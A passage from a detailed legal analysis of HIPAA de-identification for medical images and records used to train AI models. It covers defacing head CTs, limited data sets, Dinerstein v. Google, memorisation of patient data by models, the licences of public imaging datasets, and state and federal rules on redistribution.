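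These ratings are judgements by people who mostly want to share such data, which makes the high score for raw scans more persuasive. The ratings cover only brains that look normal. Many of the hospital's patients had a head CT because something was wrong, and a visible injury or an old operation makes a patient easier still to identify.

### Whether a head scan is a "comparable image"

Many researchers treat the face in a scan as covered by item 17. Jwa and colleagues report that those who follow safe harbour routinely remove it, because a face rebuilt from a scan can count as comparable to a photograph. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* calls defacing critical for any scan that can expose a face, though its reason is privacy, not the wording of the rule. The wording also supports defacing, since "comparable images" must cover something other than photographs, and a file that free software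 can turn into a recognisable face is almost as useful to an attacker as a photograph.

The opposing argument is that item 17 lists images, and a stack of slices is not an image of a face until someone renders it as one. Nobody would recognise Ellison from a cross-section at the level of her ears. If data that could be turned into a face counted as a face, the category would be hard to limit, because software can now rebuild faces even from defaced scans. Clunie and colleagues conclude that nobody has established that such reconstructions are comparable "from a technical, statistical, or legal perspective".

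The Cancer Imaging Archive has acted on the second view while guarding against the first. Until 2022 it published head scans with intact faces under an open licence. Under its *Data Usage Policy*, it moved every collection from which a face could be reconstructed to restricted access from 6 January of that year. In its *License for Limited Access Imaging Collections* (2021), the archive describes these scans as de-identified under HIPAA but concedes that re-identification is "theoretically possible". Users must promise not to run face recognition, reconstruct a face without approval, or pass the scans on. The archive does not specify which of HIPAA's two de-identification routes it relies on, and HHS has not endorsed its view.

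NIH, which is part of HHS, has proposed going further than the archive. Its draft policy (NIH, 2025) would require researchers it funds to share images of the face or head only through repositories that vet each user. The policy would cover scans of any part of the head, even after defacing. Researchers could share these scans openly if the patients had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low. NIH took comments until 18 March 2026. The draft sets conditions for research funding and does not interpret item 17, so it is not evidence of how HHS would read the Privacy Rule.

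NIH defines biometric identifiers as measurable features, such as facial images, "that are enrolled in a biometric system", a definition it took from a Justice Department rule on data security. HIPAA's list does not define the term. If a court borrowed NIH's definition, item 16 of the list would not cover the hospital's scans, because nobody has enrolled them in a biometric system.

Neuroscientists objected to the draft. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH's proposed human-data access policy* (2026), Jwa calls the controls "a little bit disproportionate" for properly de-identified scans, and an estimate from one large study of adolescents puts the cost of compliance at up to millions of dollars per institution. Access had already tightened. The Cancer Imaging Archive (2025) listed the images in one head and neck cancer collection as temporarily unavailable because of new NIH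 policies, and the National Cancer Institute's *General Commons Detailed Update* lists 35 of the archive's collections, including some of the head and neck, among the new datasets on the institute's own platform.

The stricter reading is safer for scans that yield a recognisable face. The hospital would lose some image data if it defaced the scans unnecessarily, but releasing them intact would disclose the PHI of up to 2,000 patients if the stricter reading is right.

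Item 18 needs a narrower reading. If it covered every unique feature of the body, no X-ray or scan could pass safe harbour, and item 17's separate mention of faces would be redundant. The word "identifying" in item 18 suggests a feature that someone could plausibly connect with a name, and most recipients couldn't do that with a rib cage. HHS has not confirmed this reading either.

### Whether the hospital would have actual knowledge

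If a scan with an intact face counts as a comparable image, releasing it violates item 17 regardless of what the hospital knows. The separate actual-knowledge condition matters for defaced scans, for X-rays, and for intact scans if they don't count as comparable images.

Under HHS's guidance, reading the studies does not give the hospital that knowledge. Jwa and colleagues apply this guidance to defaced scans and conclude that the scans still qualify for safe harbour. They acknowledge that HHS's interpretation could change as awareness grows, but think this is unlikely soon because the real risk after defacing is so low. That reasoning is much weaker for scans with intact faces. The table applies HHS's guidance to what this hospital might know.

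| What the hospital knows | Actual knowledge? |
|---|---|
| Researchers have matched volunteers' scans to photographs | no |
| Somebody on the internet probably has face-search software | probably not, though HHS has not considered images |
| The company has named photographs or X-rays of some patients and can match them | yes, for a release to that company |
| A scan shows a well-known patient, or an injury that was in the news | very probably, for that patient |
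| Staff displayed the face from a scan and recognised the patient | very probably, for that patient |
| The hospital's own test matched released scans to named photographs | very probably |

Safe harbour therefore discourages a hospital from testing whether its defacing works, just as it does with written reports. Expert determination is the better route for the head CTs because the expert has to measure the risk of re-identification anyway. Clunie and colleagues recommend that kind of analysis for every public collection of head scans, and defacing the scans or not releasing them if the risk is too high.

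### The hospital's head CTs and chest X-rays

How the hospital should treat the CTs depends on what the company wants to detect. Training a model to detect bleeding in the brain doesn't require the face, so the hospital should deface every scan before sharing it. The defacing tool MiDeFace takes up to eight minutes per scan, or up to about 11 days for 2,000 scans on one computer. The tool has to work on CT, so the hospital should test it on its own scans first.

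CT folders often hold several versions of the same scan, such as one processed to show bone, and the hospital must remove the face from each. A folder may also contain a three-dimensional view of the face saved for a surgeon. Item 17 covers that image on any reading, so the hospital must delete it. A person should then look at each defaced head. At ten seconds each, checking 2,000 would take under six hours.

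A model that detects broken cheekbones has to learn from the face, and defacing the scans would remove it. A hospital that shares such scans with a company should not post them online. It should have an expert assess the risk of re-identification if the scans go only to that company, under a contract that bans face reconstruction and matching. Preferably, the company would train its model inside the hospital's system.

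For the public release of the defaced CTs, the expert should assume that attackers will get better at rebuilding faces. The hospital can lower the risk by publishing less about each patient, for example by giving broad age bands and leaving out race, so that a rebuilt face has to be compared with far more people.

The chest X-rays can go to the company under safe harbour, provided that the headers and pictures contain no identifiers. The hospital should first ask whether the company holds named X-rays from other hospitals or from its own customers. If it does, an expert should assess the release instead. In either case, the contract should forbid matching the X-rays to named ones. No contract will bind the people who download the public version, and some of them may have a named X-ray of a patient. The hospital can't stop them from finding the match, but it can limit what they learn from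 it by publishing only the image and a coded finding.

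## Whether HIPAA lets de-identified data be passed on to train models

HIPAA doesn't stop the hospital from giving de-identified data to the company, and it doesn't stop the company from passing them on, whether to train models or for any other reason. The argument has four steps:

1. Data that meet the standard, by safe harbour or by expert determination, are not PHI.
2. The Privacy Rule restricts only the use and disclosure of PHI.
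3. The Rule therefore sets no conditions on what a recipient does with de-identified data, including selling them or sharing them again.
4. HHS requires no data use agreement under either route, so the recipient need not promise anything.

The second step comes from section 164.502(d), which exempts de-identified data from the Rule's requirements. The third is an argument from silence, but the silence is unlikely to be an oversight, because HHS imposed each of these limits on other data. A covered entity may not sell PHI without the patient's authorisation. It may share a limited data set for only three purposes, and the recipient must agree not to pass it on except as the data use agreement allows. HHS put the rules for limited data sets in the same section as the de-identification standard and did not extend them to de-identified data.

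HHS says of both de-identification methods that the Privacy Rule "does not limit how a covered entity may disclose" de-identified information. It adds that an institution may still ask recipients to sign a data use agreement, but that the agreement doesn't replace any of the de-identification requirements.

HHS says that de-identification supports policy assessment, life-sciences research, studies that compare treatments and "other endeavors". It gives this list as a reason for having the standard, not as a condition of using the data, so the data can also go into a commercial product. If the 50,000 X-rays meet the standard, the company can pay the hospital for them, train a pneumonia detector, sell the detector and then sell the X-rays to a competitor. Contracts, state laws or other federal rules may forbid some of that, but HIPAA does not.

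The weak point is whether the data meet HIPAA's de-identification standard. The same data can meet it for one recipient but not for another, and hospitals sometimes wrongly believe that their data meet it.

### Recipients whom nobody assessed

An expert determination covers the risk that an "anticipated recipient" could identify a patient. Suppose the expert approves giving the radiologists' reports to the company because the company holds no named patient records. Two years later, the company sells the reports to a data broker that has named pharmacy records for much of Vermont. The broker might well identify Margaret Ellison from her age, her pacemaker and an antibiotic prescription that fits her pneumonia.

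Whether the hospital is at fault depends on what it could expect when it released the reports. If the contract let the company resell them, the expert should have considered buyers like the broker, and a determination that ignored them doesn't meet the regulation. If the contract banned resale, the hospital had good reason to expect the reports to stay with the company, and its determination probably stands. That would match HHS's view of expired determinations, but HHS's guidance doesn't discuss resale.

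The company is in a better legal position than the hospital in both cases because it is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. Reselling the data can breach its contract but cannot violate the Privacy Rule.

Safe harbour doesn't mention anticipated recipients, so data that meet it can seemingly go to anyone. However, a hospital fails its actual-knowledge condition if someone tells it that the recipient can identify patients. HHS doesn't say whether this extends to a later recipient, such as a partner that, according to the company, holds named X-rays from Vermont clinics. The regulation's wording is that the information "could be used" to identify someone, without specifying by whom, so the cautious reading is that the partner counts.

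A public release reaches people who could identify some patients, but that possibility alone doesn't rule out safe harbour. Somewhat perversely, a hospital can lose safe harbour because of what it learns by questioning a recipient in detail, yet keep it if it asks nothing and posts the files publicly. The hospital should still put its questions to the company in writing, and ask the same questions about everyone else who will receive the data.

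### When de-identification has failed

If the hospital sends the company 50,000 X-rays and 40 of them still show the patient's name in a corner, the hospital has disclosed PHI, even if both parties called the images de-identified.

The other 49,960 are probably unaffected if the hospital used safe harbour, because the hospital can check each patient's record against the list of identifiers. If it relied on an expert's finding instead, a serious flaw in the expert's method could invalidate the finding for every patient, because one method is usually applied to the whole collection. A single successful re-identification doesn't prove such a flaw, since the standard allows for a very small risk.

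HIPAA's Breach Notification Rule then applies to the hospital. Under this rule, an impermissible disclosure is presumed to be a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. If it can't, it must notify each affected patient within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more patients, the hospital must also notify HHS within the same period, and if more than 500 of them live in one state, it must notify the news media there.

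The hospital's chance of avoiding this depends heavily on where the data went. If only the company received it, and the company confirms in writing that it found and deleted the 40 images before using them, the hospital has a reasonable case. It has almost no case if it posted the images publicly and strangers downloaded them.

The Privacy Rule does not require the company, or anyone who bought copies from it, to delete the 40 images, notify anyone or retrain their models. The hospital can enforce its contract with the company, but it has no contract with the later buyers. Nearly all the legal consequences therefore fall on the institution that released the data, which by then has the least control over them.

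Whether the Privacy Rule applies to properly de-identified data after someone re-identifies it also depends on who does so. If a clinic that is a covered entity downloads the public X-rays, recognises one as its own patient's and adds the finding to her chart, the record it holds is PHI again. If the data broker makes the same match, the Privacy Rule doesn't apply to the result.

### The limited data set

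HIPAA's limited data set is a middle option for a hospital that needs to keep exact dates in its data. According to Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a law firm's compilation of HHS's commentary, HHS added this option when it revised the Privacy Rule in 2002, after hearing many concerns that the de-identification standard could curtail important research, public health work and health-care operations.

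A hospital makes a limited data set by removing sixteen of safe harbour's eighteen kinds of identifier. It may leave in the other two, which are dates and the final catch-all item, "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". It must remove street addresses but may keep the town, state and ZIP code. It doesn't need an expert to do this. The table shows what this means for Ellison's record and for the company.

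| | De-identified data (safe harbour) | Limited data set |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | not PHI | PHI |
| Date of X-ray | 2024 | 2 June 2024 |
| Age | 90 or older | 93 |
| Home | Vermont, 000 | Canaan, Vermont 05903 |
| Purposes allowed | any | research, public health, health-care operations |
| Agreement with the recipient | optional | compulsory |
| Payment to the hospital | allowed | the cost of preparing and sending the data, unless patients authorise a sale |
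| Posting on a public website | allowed | not allowed |

A limited data set doesn't solve the problem of the head CTs, because its sixteen identifiers also include "any comparable images".

The regulation prescribes what the data use agreement must contain. According to eCFR, it has to state the permitted uses and who may use or receive the data. The recipient must promise to:

- use and disclose the data only as the agreement or another law allows
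- protect them with appropriate safeguards
- report any use or disclosure outside the agreement that it learns of
- hold its agents to the same restrictions
- not identify patients or contact them

The company can redistribute the data within these limits. It could give the data to a contractor that helps it label X-rays, provided that the contractor accepts the same terms. The agreement could also name a university as a second recipient. But the agreement can't authorise the company to do anything that the Privacy Rule would forbid the hospital to do, so it can't permit resale to a broker or a public download. An open website has no list of permitted recipients, and the people who download from it haven't agreed to any terms.

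The restriction to research may also exclude some model training. The Privacy Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A published study of how well a model predicts pneumonia fits that definition. It is much less clear that a company's private work on its next product does. A hospital that treats a project as research should get a description of the project that supports doing so.

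A hospital that knows of a recipient's pattern of serious violations of the agreement must take reasonable steps to end them (NIH, 2019). If those steps fail, it must stop sending the recipient PHI and notify HHS. Breaking the agreement violates the Privacy Rule if the recipient is itself a covered entity, and is a breach of contract if the recipient is a company that HIPAA doesn't cover.

### Dinerstein v. Google

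The best-known lawsuit over health records shared for machine learning depended partly on the difference between de-identified data and a limited data set. In May 2017 Google announced that it would work with the University of Chicago on models to predict medical events, such as hospital readmission. Under an agreement signed in December 2016, the university's medical centre sent Google the records of every adult patient who used its services between 1 January 2010 and 30 June 2016.

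The main account of the facts is in *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. The records included demographics, diagnoses, procedures, medicines, laboratory values, vital signs, dates of service and doctors' free-text notes. The University of California, San Francisco supplied records for the same study without the dates or notes.

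UChicago Medicine said in *Getting more from electronic health records* that the models used "de-identified data", but the agreement with Google called the same records a "Limited Data Set", which is a different category under HIPAA. Because the records kept their dates of service, they could have qualified as de-identified only through a sound expert determination.

Matt Dinerstein, who had two short stays at the hospital in June 2015, sued Google and the university on behalf of all the patients. He said Google could match the times of his visits to the dates in the records because its apps had recorded his phone's location while he was there.

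The method is plausible. Suppose a hospital admits 100 adults a day and an attacker knows one patient's arrival and departure dates. Perhaps 20 others arrived and left on the same dates. If the attacker also knows the dates of a second stay that month, probably nobody else matches both. But Dinerstein did not allege that Google had tried this, and Justia's short case summary, *Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023), notes that the agreement prohibited Google from identifying any patient.

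HIPAA doesn't let patients sue over violations, so Dinerstein relied on Illinois law. His main claim was breach of contract. On admission he had signed a form in which the university promised that any use of his information would comply with federal law and its privacy notice. The notice said the university would get his written permission before any sale of his medical information.

On 4 September 2020, Chief Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer held that a contract could include a promise to obey HIPAA, and that a patient could sue over that promise even though he couldn't sue under HIPAA itself. She had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true, so she decided only whether they could support a claim.

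She then considered whether the university had kept the promise. The Privacy Rule might have allowed it to share the records for research either as a limited data set or with a review board's approval, and Dinerstein had not alleged facts that ruled out either. For instance, he hadn't said that the notes contained any of the sixteen listed identifiers, and the agreement appeared on its face to meet the requirements.

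The university did worse on the ban on selling PHI. Three findings led to that result:

1. The records were plausibly PHI, because they kept the dates of service and Dinerstein alleged that any expert determination was either missing or wrong.
2. The university received something in return, a perpetual licence to use Google's trained models and their predictions for its own non-commercial research.
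3. The licence counted as payment. The regulation defines a sale by "remuneration", which can be indirect and need not be money, and a licence is not a fee to cover the cost of preparing data.

Pallmeyer concluded that Dinerstein had plausibly alleged a sale without his authorisation, but dismissed the case because he couldn't show financial loss. He argued that part of his hospital bill had paid for privacy, and that Google or the university owed him a royalty. She rejected the first as too vague and the second because he had no property right in his records. She also declined to create a new claim for breach of medical confidentiality in Illinois, although courts in some other states, including Vermont, recognise one.

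The claim against Google for causing the breach failed instead because Dinerstein had not shown that Google intended the university to break its promises, and the university had assured Google in writing that it was entitled to share the data. The company in the hospital's case will want the same assurance, and a hospital that gives it should be sure the data is properly de-identified.

Dinerstein appealed. On 11 July 2023, in *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC*, three Seventh Circuit judges ruled against him on narrower grounds. According to the docket on PacerMonitor, they changed the judgment to a dismissal for lack of standing and affirmed it as changed. To have standing in federal court, a person who sues must have suffered a real injury or face an imminent one.

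According to Midpage's unofficial summary, *Matt Dinerstein v. Google LLC* (2023), the judges held that a broken promise doesn't count as an injury without some concrete harm. They found that sharing anonymised records was not a concrete harm in itself, and that the risk of Google identifying Dinerstein was speculative, since it had promised not to and had not tried. His theories about overpayment and royalties failed because he had lost no money.

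An article in Colorado Lawyer (2024) criticises the contract ruling for relying on three recent Supreme Court cases and seemingly disregarding others that arguably pointed the other way. According to Garmisa, a columnist in a Chicago legal newspaper, federal judges in New York and the District of Columbia have since rejected the Seventh Circuit's approach to broken contracts. A patient with the same complaint might therefore get further in another federal court, or in a state court, where the federal rule on standing doesn't apply.

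Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023) calls the decision "a major win for privacy compliance officers". The defendants won, but the decision didn't approve what they had done. No court decided whether the records were properly de-identified, whether Google's location data made it a recipient who could identify patients, or whether the licence was payment for PHI. Pallmeyer's view of the licence is the fullest reasoning on the last question, but it isn't binding on anyone because the appeal court's ruling means that a federal court had no power to decide the case.

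The licence is the part most relevant to the hospital, since the company might offer free use of the finished triage tool instead of paying for the scans. If the data are de-identified, the ban on selling PHI doesn't apply and the hospital can accept. If they are a limited data set, the deal would be a sale under Pallmeyer's reasoning and would need every patient's authorisation. If the hospital believes it has de-identified the data but has left the dates in, it may have committed two violations, an improper disclosure and an improper sale.

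Before it signs, the hospital should also check that its contract, privacy notice and press release all describe the data the same way.

### Whether releasing a model releases the data

The Chicago agreement let the university have its records returned or destroyed. It separately defined a "Trained Model" as a set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's predictions. Returning or destroying the records does not change those numbers. If the parameters can be used to reproduce some of the records, a company that deletes the data and publishes the model has still passed on part of the data.

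Researchers call this memorisation, and it is most visible in image generators. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data*, trained generators on several collections of medical scans. These models learn to turn random noise into realistic scans, which hospitals hope to share in place of real ones. The team used software to find generated scans that were copies of training scans. On average, 68.7% of the generated scans were copies, and the models had memorised 37.2% of the patients' data.

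These rates don't carry over directly to the hospital's X-rays, because they depend on the copy-detection software and on how the team trained the models. Dar and colleagues found that larger collections and smaller models reduced memorisation, and that training for too long increased it. Still, a hospital that publishes "synthetic" X-rays, assuming they show no real person, could be publishing real patients' X-rays.

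De-identification can itself contribute to memorisation. Dutt (2025), in *The Devil is in the Prompts*, studied models that generate chest X-rays from written descriptions. The models were trained on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of X-rays and reports in which a marker replaces each identifier that the curators removed. They memorised the descriptions containing these markers most strongly, and existing methods of suppressing memorisation when the model runs did not fix this. This is a reason to replace identifiers with realistic false ones, or to rewrite the sentence, if the hospital's reports will train an image generator.

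A good model trained on health records should be able to guess a great deal about a patient it has never seen, so a correct guess doesn't prove that it memorized the patient's record. If it predicts that a 93-year-old with a pacemaker takes a blood thinner, it may be applying a general pattern. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2025) presents tests to distinguish such guesses from recall of one person's record, and applies them to a public model. The more an attacker already knew about a patient, the more likely the model was to reveal something else. That reduces the practical danger, since someone who already has a dozen of a patient's test results with their dates probably has the patient's record. The danger remains for a patient with a rare and sensitive diagnosis, because a few facts may be enough to identify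 them.

HHS's 2012 de-identification guidance doesn't mention trained models, so whether a model counts as protected health information (PHI) depends on the Privacy Rule's definitions. HHS says the rule protects identifiable health information "in any form or medium". If someone can type a prompt and get back a patient's X-ray with her name on it, it is hard to see why storing the image as parameters should matter. But nobody can read a patient's record directly from the parameters, and most models will never reproduce most of their training data. Treating every model trained on PHI as PHI would also stop a hospital from sharing even a simple risk score calculated from its own patients.

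The sensible reading, between these two, is that a model should count as PHI only to the extent that someone could use it to recover identifiable information. Whether a model is PHI therefore depends on the status of its training data, as the table shows for a model that can reproduce some of its records.

| The model learned from | What releasing it could amount to |
|---|---|
| Safe-harbour data | sharing de-identified data again, which HIPAA allows |
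| Data that an expert approved for the company only | sharing them with recipients whom the expert did not assess |
| A limited data set | a further disclosure of PHI, which the agreement probably forbids |
| Identifiable records | a disclosure of PHI |

Training a model can also make a failure in de-identification harder to repair. If 40 X-rays still carried names when training began, deleting the files doesn't remove whatever the model learned from them, and the only sure remedy may be to retrain it without them.

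The risk of revealing patient data also depends on the kind of model. A pneumonia detector takes in an X-ray and outputs one number, so it can reveal very little of anyone else's scan. A generator that draws X-rays or writes reports can output a whole record. If the company publishes a generator's parameters, anyone can probe it without a limit on the number of attempts.

This affects the arrangement that earlier seemed safest for the radiologists' reports and the undefaced head CTs, in which the company trains its model inside the hospital's own system. The model leaves the hospital even though the records don't, and the hospital may have chosen this arrangement because the records were too revealing to release. Before the model is released to the company, the hospital should have it generate many outputs and compare them with the training records, first with software and then by eye for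 the closest matches. The expert who assessed the arrangement should review the results and decide whether the company may have the model and, separately, whether it may publish it.

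## Contracts, state laws and other federal rules that restrict redistribution

HIPAA lets the company pass on the hospital's de-identified X-rays, so any limit has to come from the hospital's contract, state law or other federal rules. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, but a statute can also bind a stranger who downloads the files, which matters most for the public release.

### Terms of four public image collections

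In *Copycats* (2024), Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues recorded the licences and conditions of ten widely used medical image datasets, fewer than half of which had a licence. The table covers three of those datasets, all chest X-ray collections, and the Cancer Imaging Archive, which hosts a fourth. The terms shown are from around 2024. Hosts can revise them, and NIH has since tightened access to some of the archive's scans, so developers should read the current agreement before downloading data.

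| Collection | Who may have the data | May they pass it on? | May they train a commercial model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital | people who prove their identity, take a course on human-subjects research and sign an agreement | no | only as scientific research, so product work is doubtful |
| CheXpert, from Stanford | anyone who registers and accepts the agreement | no | no |
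| ChestX-ray14, from NIH | anyone | yes, with credit to NIH | yes |
| Cancer Imaging Archive, open collections | anyone | yes, with credit | usually, but some licences forbid commercial use |
| Cancer Imaging Archive, restricted collections | approved users who sign an agreement | no | depends on the collection |

PhysioNet, the research platform that hosts MIMIC-CXR, has the strictest terms. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes an agreement in which users promise not to share the data or re-identify anyone, and to publish the code behind any paper. The platform's standard licence also limits users to "lawful use in scientific research and no other". Company engineers can sign it, but they would have trouble arguing that a triage tool for sale is scientific research. PhysioNet has told users that sending the data to an outside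 chatbot service counts as sharing, and that they should also treat models trained on its MIMIC collections as sensitive.

Stanford requires each colleague who wants to use CheXpert to register separately. NIH attached no formal licence to ChestX-ray14, but the notes it released with the files describe use as unrestricted.

Most open collections in the Cancer Imaging Archive carry a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone copy, sell or train on the data if they credit the source. Each later recipient gets the same rights directly from the original licensor, and nobody who passes the data on may add conditions. The archive asks its own users not to identify patients, but someone who gets the files from one of those users has not made that promise. The licence is therefore unsuitable for a hospital that wants the promise from everyone who holds its X-rays.

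### Copies on public platforms

Kaggle and Hugging Face are websites where anyone can upload a dataset for others to train on. In May 2024, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues searched them for copies of well-known medical collections, starting with the ISIC archive of skin photographs. They found 27 datasets related to ISIC on Hugging Face and 640 on Kaggle. The Kaggle versions took up 2.35 TB, about 62 times the 38 GB of the original files. Kaggle also had 350 datasets related to BraTS, a set of brain tumour scans, and 24 related to INBreast, a set of mammograms that one person had uploaded "as a backup".

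Most of these copies are probably legal. ISIC's licences allow copying, some of them only for non-commercial use, and many of the Kaggle versions add material such as cropped images or outlines of each lesion. However, several popular versions, with around 13,000 downloads, gave no source or no licence, so their users could not know which conditions applied. Another dataset was mislabelled, with the title "ACDC lung" on images of hearts.

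The clearest sign of a breach was a copy of MIMIC-CXR on Hugging Face with no documentation. Unless PhysioNet had given permission, the uploader either broke the agreement or got the files from someone who did. The thousands of people who can reach that page have not taken the required course or signed the agreement.

The licence shown for a dataset can also change as the dataset is copied and listed elsewhere. Papers with Code, a site that indexed datasets, showed a Creative Commons licence for DRIVE, a set of eye images, but DRIVE's creators told Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues that they had never specified one. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) reports that 16% of the competition tasks it examined used data with no identifiable licence, and that for 20% the website, design document and publication gave conflicting licences. Data without a licence are not free to use,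 because the owner reserves all rights by default, at least in whatever copyright can protect.

Developers then merge these datasets into larger ones. *Dataset Collections* (Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues, 2026) assembled 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and compared them by perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or lightly edits an image. It found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs, involving 65,000 scans. For example, one set of liver CTs had gone into two larger collections, both of which went into a third. Of the 12 earlier merged collections it lists, 10 had only limited records of where their images came from, and the other 2 relied on filenames.

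Kirchhoff and colleagues worry mainly that the same scan can end up in both the training data and the test data, which makes a model look better than it is. Duplicates also matter to the hospital. If it discovers Margaret Ellison's name on a published X-ray and deletes the file, copies may survive in collections whose owners don't know that the image came from the hospital.

### What a contract can do about copies

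Copyright binds everyone, so it would normally let the hospital act against a stranger who downloads the company's leaked copy. But the US Copyright Office won't register X-rays, CTs and other diagnostic images because it considers them machine-produced, without enough human authorship. The radiologists' reports have human authors, so the hospital has a stronger basis for demanding their removal. To get the images removed, it would depend heavily on the platform's rules and goodwill.

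The contract therefore has to make a leak less likely and easier to trace. Besides the bans on re-identification and on matching images, the hospital should ask for terms that:

- forbid any transfer without the hospital's written consent, and bind every approved recipient to the same terms
- require the company to report a leak within days and to ask platforms to remove the copies
- fix a reasonable sum in advance for each breach, because actual losses are hard to prove

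A data provider can also give each recipient a different set of random study numbers. If the files appear on Kaggle, staff can use the numbers to identify whose copy was leaked, unless the uploader has changed them. A private list of perceptual hashes would help staff find the images, though Kirchhoff and colleagues warn that hashing alone can't catch every duplicate. Jiménez-Sánchez (2025) argues for managing medical datasets throughout their lives and offers a public tool that tracks later work based on each one.

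The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against some broken promises that the hospital can't. In 2023, it fined GoodRx, a drug-discount company, $1.5 million for sharing users' prescription details with Facebook and Google after promising not to, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*. The FTC used consumer protection law because HIPAA never applied to the company. If the training company tells the public that it never resells patients' scans and then does so, it risks similar action.

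### California's ban and compulsory clauses

California has the most detailed state rules on this subject. In 2020 its legislature passed AB 713, which added section 1798.148 and several related provisions to the Civil Code. They cover data from patient records that has been de-identified to HIPAA's standard. Nobody may re-identify such data, or try to, except for treatment, payment and health-care operations, public health, regulated research, legal duties and testing.

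The testing exception lets a hospital hire someone to try to re-identify patients in its files before release. The contract must ban any other use of the names the tester recovers and require the tester to return or destroy them when the work ends.

Since 1 January 2021, a contract to sell or license de-identified patient data must also include three provisions, or something close to them, if either party lives or does business in California:

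1. a statement that the data include de-identified patient information
2. a statement that the law forbids the buyer to re-identify it
3. a requirement that the buyer give the data only to third parties whose own contracts impose the same or stricter restrictions, unless the law requires otherwise

A Vermont hospital needs these clauses if the company does any business in California, as nearly every large developer does. In *AB 713 CCPA's new de-identification amendment*, the law firm BCLP notes that this requirement arguably goes beyond the original scope of the state's consumer privacy act. The firm also thinks the hospital probably keeps its safe harbour for the original transfer if a recipient secretly re-identifies the data.

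The third clause restricts redistribution of the data, which HIPAA does not. The company may resell the X-rays to a competitor that signs the same terms, but it can't post them on Kaggle, because people who download them there haven't signed those terms.

It is less clear whether the hospital may do so itself. Posting files online with no terms probably doesn't create a contract, so the compulsory clauses seem not to apply. But if the hospital attaches a Creative Commons licence, a Californian who downloads the files becomes a licensee, and that licence contains none of the three clauses. It would be odd if offering a generous licence broke the law when offering no terms did not, but the wording allows that result. The hospital can avoid the question by requiring each visitor to accept a short agreement that contains the clauses. Either way, the ban on re-identification applies to downloaders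 who are within the jurisdiction of California's courts.

If a for-profit company covered by the consumer privacy act sells or discloses de-identified patient data, it must also state this in its privacy policy and name the HIPAA method used to de-identify the data. Patients generally can't sue over any of these provisions, so enforcement depends on the state.

### Texas and newer state laws

Texas forbids anyone to re-identify, or try to re-identify, the subject of protected health information (PHI) without consent, where state or federal law requires that consent (Health and Safety Code, section 181.151). A court would probably apply this ban to de-identified data, because there would be little point in forbidding people to identify patients whom the records already identify. Read strictly, though, the ban might not cover the company's X-rays, because data stop being PHI once a hospital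 has de-identified them. Texas does not require any contract clauses, and section 181.151 doesn't stop the company from passing data on.

The consumer privacy laws that many states have adopted since 2018 often define de-identified data by what the holder promises as well as by what the data contain. Tovino describes standards that require the holder to commit publicly to keeping data de-identified and to bind recipients by contract. Washington's My Health My Data Act takes this approach, and patients can sue under it. Most of these laws, including Washington's, exempt hospital records de-identified to HIPAA's standard, so they matter much more to a company that collects heart rates from its own smartwatches than to one that uses those records.

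New York's legislature has also passed a Health Information Privacy Act, and the ACLU's *Protect New Yorkers' Private Health Information* urges Governor Hochul to sign it. Before sharing data with a New York company, the hospital should check whether the bill has become law and whether it exempts HIPAA-de-identified data.

### The Justice Department's bulk-data rule

A Justice Department national-security rule (28 CFR Part 202), which took effect on 8 April 2025, restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive data to certain countries. Unlike HIPAA, it applies to health data even if they are "anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". The department did not rely on HIPAA's de-identification standard because it was concerned that a foreign government could combine large datasets and identify the people in them.

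As issued, the rule names China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also restricts dealings with "covered persons", who include foreign companies based in those countries or at least half owned by them, people who live there, and foreigners who work for such companies or for those countries' governments. An American subsidiary of a Chinese company isn't a covered person unless the department designates it as one.

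The rule applies when the data a sender gives one recipient within 12 months cover more than a set number of Americans, even if the sender splits the data into several files.

| Kind of data | Applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale molecular data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
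| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Other listed identifiers, linked to one another | 100,000 people |

The hospital's 50,000 X-rays are well over the limit. Its 2,000 head CTs would be under it if the hospital sent nothing else. The lower limit for biometric identifiers wouldn't apply to the CTs, since no biometric system has enrolled the patients' faces.

What the hospital or the company may do depends on the kind of deal:

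- **Selling or licensing the data to a covered person.** The rule forbids this, whatever the contract contains.
- **Selling or licensing them to any other foreign buyer, such as a German company.** The contract must forbid the buyer to resell the data to a listed country or covered person. The American seller must report known or suspected violations within 14 days.
- **Giving covered persons access as suppliers, employees or investors.** This is lawful only with security measures that the federal cybersecurity agency has specified. A company that hires a labelling firm in China to outline pneumonia on the X-rays would need them.

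In one of the department's examples, a company trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, knowing that the chatbot can reproduce the data. Selling a subscription to a covered person then counts as supplying the data. The same would apply to the hospital's company if it sold a report-writing model that had memorised patients' reports, but not if it sold a pneumonia detector.

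The rule is less strict about research. In another of the department's examples, an American researcher exchanges data with a colleague in a listed country to write a paper, and no money or other benefit changes hands. This is not a forbidden sale, but it would become one if a university in that country paid for the study on condition that it receive the data. The rule also exempts work under federal grants and some data from clinical trials. But NIH separately bars institutions in the listed countries from its controlled-access repositories.

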